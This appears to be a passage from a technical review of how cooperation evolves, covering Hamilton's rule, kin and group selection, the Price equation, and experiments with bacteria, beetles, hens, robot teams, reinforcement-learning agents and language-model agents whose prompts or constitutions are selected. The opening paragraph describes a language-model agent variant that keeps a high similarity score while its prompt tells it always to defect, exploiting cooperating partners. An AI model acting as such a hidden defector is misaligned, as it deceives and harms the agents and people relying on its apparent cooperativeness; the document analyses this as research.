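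Selection could still act on how agents respond to such similarity scores. Suppose a platform calculates similarity from the underlying model and ignores the prompt. A variant whose prompt also tells it to always defect keeps its high score, so its partners keep cooperating, and it earns 3 points while they earn none. It is a faker like the one in the greenbeard example. Scores based on how the complete agents, including their prompts, behave in the same game would expose it, provided the other agents paid attention to how a score was calculated.

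Current models mostly ignore where a similarity score comes from. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests and the game itself, and the source made little difference. Two of the sources were sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had assigned to the agents. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

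Asking models to judge the similarity themselves creates another weakness. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models' answers differed so much that the measured similarity scores led almost all the models to defect, for an average payoff of 1.02 (mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation 2). After reading each other's answers and explanations, the models judged themselves far more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that such cooperation may be poorly grounded and that agents tend to overestimate their similarity to other models. This is a reason to keep similarity scores out of the prompt in an evolutionary experiment that aims to measure the effect of r.

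### The dispute over how general the rule is

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that the theory behind Hamilton's rule had little value for explaining social evolution. Their test case was eusociality, in which workers, such as those of ants and termites, give up reproduction to help others reproduce. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) recounts that Wilson had once been a leading supporter of the theory, and that 137 people signed one of the critical replies.

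The disagreement is partly about what b and c mean. If they are payoffs fixed in advance, as in the donation game, the critics are right that rb > c can fail whenever the effects of two individuals' behaviour do not simply add up. Defenders answer that b and c were always meant to be total effects on the number of descendants over a full life cycle, and that one can estimate them by regression. Defined that way, the rule always gives the correct direction of selection.

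The critics' best argument is that the rule loses its predictive power when it is defended this way. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) points out that the regression uses offspring numbers, so the researcher already knows whether the trait increased before calculating b and c. *Nowak et al. reply* accordingly denies that the approach is a "constructive theory" and recommends evolutionary game theory or population genetics, which derive the outcome from a stated model.

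Suppose the donation game, with r = 0.2, b = 3 and c = 1, also gives two cooperators one extra point each when they meet. The last two columns below show the values of b and c that a linear regression would return.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's lead | Fitted b | Fitted c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.12 | 3.23 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% | +0.20 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

Cooperators decline below a quarter of the population and spread above it. The fitted rule is correct in every row, since r times the fitted b exceeds the fitted c exactly when cooperators do better than defectors. But someone who measured b and c when cooperators were 10% of the population, and assumed both were constant, would predict that cooperation could never spread at this relatedness.

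Defenders can accept the table and still find the rule useful. Wild and West allow the regression coefficients to change with the population's average behaviour, and interpret them as the effects of a small change in what one individual does. They also point to the hypotheses this way of thinking has produced, on subjects from sex ratios to the virulence of parasites. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller argued that relatedness does matter in models like those Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had used. Nowak and Allen (2015) objected in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* that these models added hypothetical phenomena with no bearing on how eusociality evolved. The defenders' strongest point is probably the reply by Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that if a model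 holds relatedness constant, other factors will explain the differences that remain, as Hamilton's rule implies.

van Veelen's solution is a family of rules, one for each model of how behaviour affects fitness. Where effects are linear and independent, both sides agree that the classical rb > c applies. For the game with the extra point, the condition gains a term:

rb + [r + (1 − r)x]d > c,

where d is the bonus for mutual cooperation. Putting in the numbers above gives x > 0.25, the tipping point in the table. van Veelen also suggests a sign that a model fits: its coefficients stay the same as the population changes.

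If the payoffs in an experiment with AI agents are additive by design and the agents follow fixed strategies, rb > c is a prediction that the experimenter can write down before the run. Agents that respond to their partners may create interaction effects that are not in the payoff table. To check for these effects, the experimenter can estimate b and c separately in generations where cooperators are rare and in generations where they are common. If the estimates differ, the regression needs an interaction term.

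## Selection within groups and between groups

Cooperation can also spread through competition between groups. If cooperative groups outproduce the others by enough to outweigh the defectors' advantage within each group, cooperators become more common in the whole population even though their share falls in every group. Biologists long treated this idea, group selection, as a rival to kin selection, the process that Hamilton's rule describes. When payoffs are additive, the two are mathematically equivalent.

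### Two groups of ten

Group A has eight cooperators and two defectors, and group B has two cooperators and eight defectors. Every agent leaves 5 copies plus 3 times the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator then leaves one copy fewer. (The fractions below are averages.)

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators before | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Copies per cooperator | 6.4 | 4.6 | 6.04 |
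| Copies per defector | 7.4 | 5.6 | 5.96 |
| Total copies | 66 | 54 | 120 |
| Copies of cooperators | 51.2 | 9.2 | 60.4 |
| Share of cooperators after | 0.776 | 0.170 | 0.503 |

In each group a defector leaves one more copy than a cooperator, so the cooperators' share falls in both. But eight of the ten cooperators live in group A, where both types leave more copies than in the other group, and only two of the ten defectors live there. The average cooperator in the whole population therefore leaves slightly more copies than the average defector, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

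### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory late in life, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, let w be the number of copies an agent leaves, and write E for an average over agents. If copies are exact, the share of cooperators in the next generation is E(wz)/E(w). Subtracting the present share, E(z), leaves

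change in the share of cooperators = Cov(w, z) / E(w).

The covariance is positive when agents with a high z tend to leave more copies than average. For a population in groups of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts. A third term allows for copies that differ from their parents:

E(w) × change = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) inside each group + E(w × Δz).

The first term measures selection between groups. In it, W is a group's average number of copies per member and Z is its share of cooperators, so the term is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more copies per member. The second term measures selection within groups. It is the covariance inside each group, averaged over the groups, so differences between groups do not affect it. In the third term, which Gardner calls transmission, Δz is the difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself.

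In the example, group A averages 6.6 copies per member and group B 5.4, which are 0.6 above and below the population average of 6. Their cooperator shares are 0.3 above and below the average of 0.5. The covariance between groups is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and dividing by 6 gives +0.030. Within a group with cooperator share p, the covariance is −p(1 − p), because cooperators leave one fewer copy. This is −0.16 in both groups, and dividing by 6 gives −0.027. Copying is exact, so the third term is zero. The total is +0.003, which is the rise from 0.500 to 0.503.

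The third term, transmission, matters more for language-model agents than for most animals. New agents that write their own strategies, as in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, can be systematically more or less generous than their parents. If cooperation rises in a run only through this term, selection has not favoured it within or between groups.

### The kin account of the same numbers

The kin account starts from relatedness to the whole group, R, which is the fraction of the population's total variance in z that lies between groups. Half the agents cooperate, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between the two groups' shares of cooperators is 0.3² = 0.09, so R is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. As *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* notes, this measure counts the actor as a member of its own group, so it is always positive.

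Under Hamilton's rule, cooperators gain when b/c exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Here b = 3 and c = 1, so cooperators should gain slightly, as they do. The size of the gain also matches the predicted 0.003, which is Rb − c (0.08) multiplied by the variance (0.25) and divided by average fitness (6).

The two accounts agree because of a simple rearrangement, which *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* uses to turn a kin selection model into a group selection model:

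Rb − c = (b − c)R − c(1 − R).

On the right-hand side of the equation, the first part is selection between groups and the second is selection within them. Here they equal 0.72 and −0.64, and multiplying each by 0.25/6 gives the +0.030 and −0.027 from the Price equation. Raising R increases the first part and shrinks the second. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that when similar individuals gather, each group becomes more uniform, so selection within groups has less variation to act on.

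The earlier version of relatedness, which leaves the actor out, leads to the same conclusion. A tenth of a cooperator's contribution returns to the cooperator, so its net cost is 0.7 and it gives 2.7 to the others. On average, 64% of a cooperator's fellow members cooperate, compared with 36% of a defector's, so r is 0.29. Then 0.29 × 2.7 is 0.78, which exceeds 0.7 by the same 0.08. Experimenters should not mix the two versions, for instance by comparing an r that excludes the actor with a cost that ignores the actor's returned share.

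### Why random groups are not enough

Dividing a population into groups does not by itself help cooperators. Suppose a program forms groups of n agents at random from a large population in which a share p cooperates. Chance makes some groups more cooperative than others, with a variance between groups of p(1 − p)/n. The total variance is p(1 − p), so R is just 1/n, and the condition Rb > c becomes

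b/n > c.

A cooperator gets back b/n from its own contribution. Random groups therefore favour cooperation only when this return is more than the cooperator gives up, in which case cooperating is not a sacrifice.

With the example's payoffs and random groups of ten, a cooperator gives up 1 copy and gets back 0.3. If half the population cooperates, selection between groups adds about 0.008 to the cooperators' share and selection within groups subtracts about 0.038, so cooperators fall from 50% to 47.1% in one generation. The more cooperative groups still do better, but the differences between groups are too small to offset selection within them.

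The proof requires additive payoffs. Suppose instead that every member of a group of ten gains 5 if at least five members cooperate, and nothing otherwise, while each cooperator loses 1. If half the population cooperates, there is about a 25% chance that exactly four of an agent's nine fellow members cooperate, in which case the agent's own cooperation secures the gain of 5. Cooperating therefore adds about 1.23 to its expected payoff and subtracts 1, so cooperators become more common even in random groups. If only 10% of the population cooperates, the chance that exactly four fellow members cooperate is less than 1%, and cooperators become less common.

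### What the algebra does not settle

Gardner concludes that a decades-long debate about kin and group selection was largely over nothing. Most modelers are more guarded. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies, 68 of which discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent. Only 12 of these accepted equivalence without qualification, and only three rejected it. The other 53 either limited what follows from the equivalence or made it depend on the case. One author did all the coding, and the search covered only titles and keywords, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

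Some of the remaining dispute is about causes. Suppose a trait gives its carrier one extra copy and affects nobody else, and that one group of ten has eight carriers while another has two. The between-group term of the Price equation then contains 36% of the resulting change, although group membership affected nobody's success. An alternative method, contextual analysis, regresses each agent's fitness on its own trait and its group's average. It would estimate a group effect of zero here and of 3 in the cooperation example. Gardner objects that this method still takes the individual as the unit of selection, so it does not capture group selection in the traditional sense. Contextual analysis is still the better method for finding out whether groups affect their members' success. An experimenter can check its result directly by moving agents between groups at random and seeing whether their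 success changes.

Critics say that the Price equation, like the regression form of Hamilton's rule, only restates what the researcher already knows. Van Veelen and three co-authors compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that explanation. He regards the equation as a definition of selection, not a prediction. A definition is enough for an experimenter who wants to know, after a run, how much of the change arose at each level.

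When payoffs are non-additive, the two accounts can even classify the same act differently. In the threshold game with half the population cooperating, cooperators do worse than defectors in every mixed group, so in the group account cooperation is a sacrifice that competition between groups rewards. In the kin account, which averages over all groups, cooperating raises an agent's own expected payoff by 0.23, so it is self-interested. Both accounts predict the direction of change correctly. As in the earlier game with a bonus for mutual cooperation, the figures in both accounts would no longer hold once cooperators were rare.

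### Groups that contribute members and groups that reproduce

"Group selection" covers two processes, which Martins and Nomura call multilevel selection I and II. In the first, groups are the settings in which individuals succeed or fail, and the researcher counts individuals. In the second, groups split, found new groups or die out, and the researcher counts groups. Martins and Nomura could classify 81 studies by both the process and the kind of question asked. Of these, 36 concerned the first process, 36 the second and nine combined them.

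The two groups of ten are a case of the first process. Cooperators gained because group A contributed 66 copies to the next generation and group B only 54, but the number of groups stayed at two. If the two groups keep growing under the same rule, cooperators rise to 50.9% of the population after three generations and then decline, falling below half in the sixth. By then group A contains most of the population, and defectors have been gaining within it throughout. If a program instead pools the copies and deals them into random groups of ten, cooperators decline immediately. A lasting increase requires a process that keeps restoring the differences between groups.

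The second process is the reproduction of whole groups, which can maintain those differences. When a group of cooperators splits, it produces two cooperative groups, one of which can replace a group that defectors have ruined. This requires groups to pass on their composition when they split. A highly productive group that never splits adds many individuals to the population but produces no new groups.

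### Groups that grow, split and replace others

*Evolution of Cooperation by Multilevel Selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) presents a simple model of the second process. The population has m groups, each with room for n individuals. Individuals interact only within their group, where a cooperator gives up c of its own payoff and the other members share a benefit b. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff. The offspring joins its parent's group, so cooperative groups grow faster.

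When a birth occurs in a full group, a random member of the group usually dies. With a small probability q, the group instead splits in two and a random group dies to make room. Cooperative groups are as likely to die this way as any others, and they win only because they fill up and split more often.

If splitting is rare enough, one type takes over each group before the group next splits. A new mutant's descendants must therefore take over their own group before that group's descendants can take over the population. Selection within groups favours defectors, while selection between groups favours cooperators.

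Under weak selection these advantages simply add up. In a group of n, a defector leads a cooperator by c + b/(n − 1), the small-population lead given earlier. There are n − 1 steps from one mutant to a full group, so the cooperator's total handicap is (n − 1)c + b. In the second contest, members of a cooperative group earn b − c more than members of a defecting one, and there are m − 1 steps to cover. Selection favours cooperation if

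(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b,

which simplifies to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). If there are many groups, this is close to the better-known form, b/c > 1 + n/m. Small groups help cooperators because the contest they tend to lose is shorter, and having many groups helps because the contest they tend to win is longer.

Take 20 groups of ten, with b = 3 and c = 1. The threshold is 1 + 10/18, or about 1.56, so selection should favour cooperators. If each extra point of payoff raises an individual's chance of reproducing by about 1%, a single mutant has the following chances:

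| | Takes over its group | Its group then takes over the population | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among defectors | 9.4% | 6.0% | 0.57% |
| Defector among cooperators | 10.6% | 4.1% | 0.44% |
| Mutant with no effect on payoffs | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0.50% |

The shorter formula can mislead in a small experiment. With six groups of ten, it gives a threshold of 2.67, which suggests that b/c = 3 is enough for selection to favour cooperation. The fuller formula gives 3.5. At b/c = 3, selection favours cooperation only if there are at least eight groups of ten.

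Migration makes matters harder for cooperators. If each newborn has a small probability μ of moving to another group, the condition becomes approximately

b/c > 1 + n/m + μ/q.

The threshold depends on how often individuals migrate compared with how often groups split. In the case above, if the two are equally likely, the threshold rises to roughly 2.5, and cooperation with b/c = 3 still succeeds. If migration is twice as likely as splitting, the threshold is roughly 3.5, and cooperation at that ratio fails. A defector that enters a cooperative group has a good chance of taking it over, but frequent splitting gives cooperative groups a chance to multiply before that happens.

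Traulsen and Nowak presented this process as distinct from kin selection, and challenged kin selection theorists to derive the result. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, derived exactly the same condition. Because each group becomes uniform before it splits or receives a migrant, relatedness within groups is 1 when groups compete. They then changed the life cycle so that all adults die every generation and groups divide every time. The condition kept the same form, with the average number of migrants per group in place of μ/q.

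Their derivation also shows that the threshold depends most on the assumption that competition takes place strictly between groups, so relatives do not compete with one another for places. Anyone who copies the model's group sizes but lets group members compete individually for the same places should not expect the same threshold.

### When strong competition between groups still falls short

Knowing when cooperation can spread is not enough to predict how well groups will end up doing. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, studied this in a model with very many, very large groups. Within each group, the share of defectors grows at a rate that depends on how much higher their payoff is than that of cooperators. Groups also copy themselves and replace other groups, and they do so more often when their average payoff is higher. The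 parameter λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

Cooperation survives in this model if λ exceeds

θ × (a defector's lead in an otherwise cooperative group) / (an all-cooperator group's lead over an all-defector group).

The factor θ measures how rare almost fully cooperative groups are at the start. It is 1 when all group compositions are equally common and larger when cooperative groups are scarcer. For the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold is λ = 1/2. Above it, the population's long-run average payoff is 2 − 1/λ, which is 1 at λ = 1, 1.5 at λ = 2 and 1.9 at λ = 10. When competition between groups is very strong, the average is close to 2, the highest average payoff any group can reach.

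Assortment within groups adds to the effect of competition between groups. With λ = θ = 1, cooperation requires b/c above 2 under competition between groups alone, above 5 with only a 20% chance of meeting one's own type, and above about 1.67 with both.

The outcome is different in games where a mixed group does best. Suppose that when two cooperators meet, they partly duplicate each other's work and each lose 1.5 points. A group with cooperator share x then has an average payoff of 2x − 1.5x², which is 0.5 when everyone cooperates and 0.67 when two-thirds do. Cooney and colleagues prove that the long-run average payoff cannot exceed that of the all-cooperator group, here 0.5, however large λ becomes. As λ grows without limit, the population approaches a cooperator share of one-third, the lower of the two shares that yield 0.5.

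They call this the shadow of lower-level selection. Defectors gain in every mixed group, so a group at the ideal composition soon has too many of them. Only groups with more cooperators than the ideal can replace it, and these come in the end from almost entirely cooperative groups, which do less well than the ideal mixture. The limit applies to a model in which groups copy their composition exactly and have no other way to regain cooperators. A rule that restored the best mixture each time a group reproduced would break that assumption.

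In another model, Cooney and colleagues let cooperators exert different amounts of effort. More effort helps the group but also increases the gain from exploiting its members. With one choice of payoffs, a group of cooperators does best if each exerts an effort of 5. When defectors exert no effort, with λ = 4 and θ = 1, the long-run average payoff is 20 if cooperators exert an effort of 4 and 18.75 if they exert 5. Unless competition between groups is extremely strong, the population therefore does better with moderately generous cooperators than with the most helpful ones.

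### Bacteria, beetles and hens

A laboratory test of the first kind of group selection needs control over how groups form and a public good that burdens its producers. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, engineered two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers release a molecule that switches on an antibiotic-resistance gene in any cell it enters, including nonproducers, which avoid the burden of making it. The researchers mixed the strains in different proportions and grew each mixture in antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours.

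Nonproducers grew faster than producers in every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew much larger. The correlation between a mixture's final size and its initial share of producers was 0.988. When the researchers pooled ten mixtures, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 0.105 across 19 trials. Groups A and B show the same pattern, but the effect here was much larger.

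In that experiment the researchers set the differences between groups by hand. In another, they let chance create the differences by diluting a mixture so heavily that each of 288 wells began with only a few cells. They let the cells multiply, grew them in antibiotic, pooled all the wells and repeated the cycle. With an average of two to three founders per well, producers rose from 10% to over 95% of the population in five rounds.

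The founders landed in wells at random, but they multiplied before the antibiotic was added, so the cells that shared the public good were mostly descendants of two or three founders. If founders multiply equally and average 2.5 per well, relatedness within a well is about one-half. The earlier result that random groups fail applies when the agents that form them interact immediately. Starting each group from a few agents and copying them within it before they interact creates relatedness without any sorting by type.

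The advantage between groups also depends on timing. Chuang and colleagues note that it disappears if the cultures grow until they run out of resources, because wells with few producers catch up in size. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* reports a related effect in *Pseudomonas putida*, whose producers release a molecule that collects iron. Groups with more producers grew faster at first, and producers increased overall. The increase was temporary because the benefit faded as the molecule accumulated and iron stopped limiting growth.

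ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes an ordinary breeding experiment, in which researchers measure a trait, breed from the animals with the highest or lowest values and see whether the trait changes in the next generation. A group selection experiment applies the same method to whole groups.

Wade (1976), in *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium*, kept 48 populations of flour beetles per treatment, each founded by 16 adults. Every 37 days, Wade counted the adults and founded new populations. The founders came from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. In a control treatment, every population founded one successor, so selection could act only within populations.

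Over nine such cycles, the control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. Selection among populations produced large differences in size within three or four cycles, at times more than 200% relative to the controls. It could make populations larger or smaller than the controls, partly by changing the beetles' fertility and how often they ate one another's young. Group selection thus favours whatever makes a group win, so it will spread cooperation only if cooperative groups win.

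*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* reports that selecting groups rather than individuals raises productivity in animal husbandry, because it ties each animal's success to that of its companions. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may be choosing hens that do well by injuring their cage-mates. In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, Muir (1996) instead kept or rejected whole cages based on their combined performance.

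Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 over the experiment. Some of the fall in mortality may have had causes other than selection. The unselected control hens lived one to a cage, so they could not be used to measure how much conditions in the shared cages changed from year to year.

Each of Muir's cages also held daughters of a single father, so the cage-mates were at least half-sisters. Kin selection theory would predict the same improvement, because a hen that left her cage-mates alone was helping relatives, and competition took place between cages. The experiment is good evidence that selecting among groups of relatives can quickly reduce harmful competition. It cannot show that groups of unrelated hens would have responded as well, and the theory predicts a much weaker response when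 groups are random and effects are additive.

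## Experiments that select groups of agents

Muir changed both relatedness and scoring at once, because the hens in a cage were half-sisters and also shared a score. With software agents, an experimenter can vary these separately. A group may consist of copies of one agent or a mixture of different agents, and the program may select agents to copy by their individual scores or by their group's total.

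### Robot teams bred in four ways

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried all four combinations two years before their test of Hamilton's rule. In a similar set-up, ten simulated robots steered by evolved neural networks pushed tokens to a white wall. Each population of 100 teams evolved for 300 generations, and the researchers ran each combination 20 times on each task.

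In clone teams, all ten robots carried the same genome. In mixed teams, the robots were no more alike than robots picked from the whole population. Under individual selection, a robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its own score. Under team selection, the program picked teams in proportion to their total scores. To create a new robot for mixed teams, it used one random member from each of two picked teams as the parents. A successful mixed team therefore supplied more parents, but the program never copied the whole team.

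In the most demanding task, the arena held six small and four large tokens. A small token earned one point for the robot that delivered it. A large token took at least two robots to move and earned one point for every member of the team, including those that had not helped. Robots that collected small tokens received those points as well as the points from large ones, so they always outscored team-mates that cooperated.

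| Teams | Selection on | Tokens collected in higher proportion | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Individuals | Large | Higher |
| Clones | Teams | Large | Higher |
| Mixed | Individuals | Small | Lower |
| Mixed | Teams | Large | Lower |

Team selection kept the mixed teams cooperating, but they scored no better overall than mixed teams under individual selection. Waibel and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to inefficient selection. A team's total score is a poor guide to the quality of any one member, because good genomes can end up in bad teams and bad genomes in good ones. In a simpler task that had only small tokens and required no cooperation, mixed teams under team selection did worst.

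The earlier example with groups of ten, where b = 3 and c = 1, has the same pattern. Suppose that under group scoring every member leaves its group's average number of copies, whatever its own score. If half of a large population cooperates, the cooperators' share changes in one generation by:

| | Copies follow individual scores | Copies follow the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of ten | −2.9 percentage points | +0.8 |
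| Groups of ten clones | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Clones in a group all have the same heritable trait, so it makes no difference whether the program uses individual or group scores. In the robot experiment, too, individual and team selection gave statistically indistinguishable results for clones in all three tasks, even when only the best 30% could breed. In random groups, group scoring sets the within-group term of the Price equation to zero and cooperation rises, but only a tenth as fast as among clones, because random groups of ten differ from one another only a tenth as much.

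Conflict only partly explains why clones did better. Mixed teams tested ten times as many genomes per generation as clone teams, with a tenth as many trials of each. This explained the mixed teams' lead in the task with only small tokens, since the lead disappeared when the researchers equalised the numbers. In the tasks with large tokens, clones still did better after this change, even when the researchers also rewarded only the two robots that moved a large token. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners, who change every generation, whereas a clone always works with the same kind of partner.

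Changing the reward partway through a run isolates the conflict between individual and team interests better. For 300 generations, mixed teams evolved under individual selection with five points for each of the two robots that moved a large token, and they came to collect a higher proportion of large tokens than small ones. Waibel and colleagues then gave one point to each of the ten team members instead. A large token was still worth ten points to the team, but the robots that moved it no longer gained more than their teammates. By generation 500, the robots were collecting a higher proportion of small tokens and the team score had fallen. Cooperation did not collapse completely, which the researchers attributed to neural networks too simple to tell the two kinds of token apart accurately.

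### Learning agents with a shared reward network

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) combined selection with reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Unlike the robots, these agents could learn during their lives. Five at a time were drawn from a population of 50 to play one of two games, each lasting 1,000 steps.

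In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and stop growing once a patch is bare, so picking as fast as possible ruins the orchard. In both games, a player can also give up one point to take 50 away from another player.

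Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions. In some arms it also had a small reward network, which added a bonus or penalty to the agent's own reward according to how well all the players had recently done. In the version that worked best, the reward network received a fading record of each player's rewards:

record now = 0.975 × previous record + reward at this step.

A reward therefore loses half its weight after about 27 steps. This matters in games where cleaning now produces apples for others later.

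The arm inspired by multilevel selection worked as follows:

1. The program draws five policy networks at random, and one reward network from a separate population. All five players use that reward network.
2. They play a game, and the reward network calculates each player's bonus or penalty at every step.
3. Each policy network learns from its player's own reward plus the bonus.
4. The program updates the score of each policy network with that player's own return, and the score of the reward network with the total return of all five. A single game counts for only a thousandth of the running score.
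5. Once the networks have played long enough for a fair assessment, the program favours the better-scoring policy networks when it makes copies, and does the same separately for the reward networks. It also makes small random changes to the reward networks and to settings such as the learning rate.

A copied policy network keeps what its parent learned, so agents here also inherit learned behaviour. In the other arms, each agent had its own reward network or none, and agents were matched either at random or by how cooperatively they had recently behaved.

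| Matching | Reward network | Group return in Cleanup | Group return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| By cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by all five | Equally high | Equally high |

When agents were matched at random, selection on individual returns did little to favor cooperation, as the theory of well-mixed populations predicts. In Harvest, agents with separate reward networks fined each other more often than agents with the best shared networks.

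Matching agents by cooperativeness had no effect without reward networks, probably because agents that learn only from their own apples soon stop cleaning regardless of their partners, leaving no lasting differences to match them by. The measure of cooperativeness was also imperfect. In Cleanup, it was the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, an agent counted as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, so an agent that was just bad at finding apples would have counted too. Wang and colleagues looked for a method that works with random matching because honest signals of cooperativeness are usually unavailable.

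That method succeeded mainly because the players shared a reward network. As before, relatedness must be measured separately for each inherited trait. It is 1 for the reward network, since all five players have the same one, while the policy networks are grouped at random. No reward network could therefore gain by exploiting another in the same game. The group score then adds little, just as team selection added nothing for clone robots. If the program had credited the reward network with each player's own return, the five credits would have summed to the group score. The experiment did not test five different reward networks that receive one group score, which would be the counterpart of mixed robot teams under team selection.

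The evolved reward networks differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the final weights in Cleanup as a simple rule that rewards an agent when other players are rewarded. In Harvest, two of the weights became large with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from picking too much. A variant that used each player's expected future reward instead of its recent reward did worse and was less stable, though it still did better than having no reward network when agents shared one.

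Selection still acted on individual policy networks, so a player that left the cleaning to others could collect more apples and leave more copies. But those copies kept learning from whichever shared reward network they received next, and no agent could avoid that network or replace it with a selfish one. Wang and colleagues say this is not standard multilevel selection, because the policy networks constantly move between reward networks. The experiment is good evidence that selection can find a useful shared motive, but it did not test whether that motive would persist if each agent could inherit a different one.

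### Prompts under individual and group selection

The most direct test on language models is *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026), in which the inherited trait is a prompt. According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), those prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

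This result is in the direction that the arithmetic for random groups predicts, and it matters because people do copy prompts. Its implications for competition between individual agents depend on whether members of the same group carried different prompts and whether a member that outscored the rest of its group could leave more copies. If neither was true, defectors never had the advantage within groups that makes cooperation hard to sustain.

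The starting prompts also matter, because many language models cooperate before any selection takes place. Huynh and colleagues had five models play a game in which six players each hold 40 units and may put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a stated probability. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed about an equal share whenever there was any risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, so contributing could only lose them money. For most models, these zero-risk contributions shrank when the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered.

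A population that starts out this cooperative may stay cooperative under group selection only because nothing made it less so. A neutral control can show how much selection contributed. Pilgrim and colleagues used one in their arithmetic market, where 20 agents differed only in their prompts. A language model rewrote the prompts of successful agents to create replacements for bankrupt ones. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, where the program removed agents and chose parents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise under selection, so rewriting alone might account for much of the improvement.

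A model that rewrites prompts might make them kinder or more selfish even without selection. The control for a group experiment should therefore keep the same groups and rewriting but choose at random which groups to copy. It needs many runs because a few groups can come to dominate by luck. Even with 20 separate agents, an average of only 6.7 founding lineages remained at the end of Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs.

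### Evolving one set of rules for a whole society

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied selection at a still higher level. Each generation inherits constitutions, which are written lists of rules given to every agent in a small society. The program scores each society as a whole from 0 to 1 on its productivity, survival and level of conflict, and a language model writes new versions of the constitutions whose societies score well.

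The society has six agents in two teams of three, on a grid of 36 squares. Within 40 turns, one team must gather 150 units of wood and the other 120 of stone and 30 gems. Each agent can see only the squares around it. Over the run, an "Overseer" eliminates four of the six agents. The society fails unless each team has a survivor and both projects are complete. Random elimination would eliminate one whole team 40% of the time, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs of survivors are from the same team.

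| Constitution | Stability score |
|---|---|
| Adversarial rules | 0 |
| "Be helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5, which knew how the program would score the society | 0.332 |

*Internal vs. External* (2026) evolved constitutions for the same kind of world, and the best one scored an average of 0.500 over ten runs with different random seeds. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose that constitution for its average on those same runs. Even so, a search guided by the score appears to find better rules than a capable model that is given the score but does not search.

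Kumar and colleagues evolve their constitutions on several "islands", each a separate population of candidate constitutions. Search methods often separate populations this way to avoid settling too early on one solution. The islands are not groups of agents in the sense of multilevel selection. All six agents in a society follow the same constitution, so the Overseer cannot select between rules by removing agents.

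In *Internal vs. External*, the highest-priority rule of the best constitution is to deposit any needed resource at once. The next is to stay well above the lowest-scoring team-mate, because every ten turns the Overseer eliminates the agent with the lowest total deposits. This rule can't save everyone, since four agents will be eliminated however hard they all work, but it probably helps the society because agents that compete over deposits finish the projects sooner. As with Wade's beetles, selection between groups favoured whatever raised the group's score, which in this case included rivalry within the team. In a social dilemma, by contrast, an agent gets ahead of its team-mates by giving less.

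### Does the cooperation survive selection on individuals?

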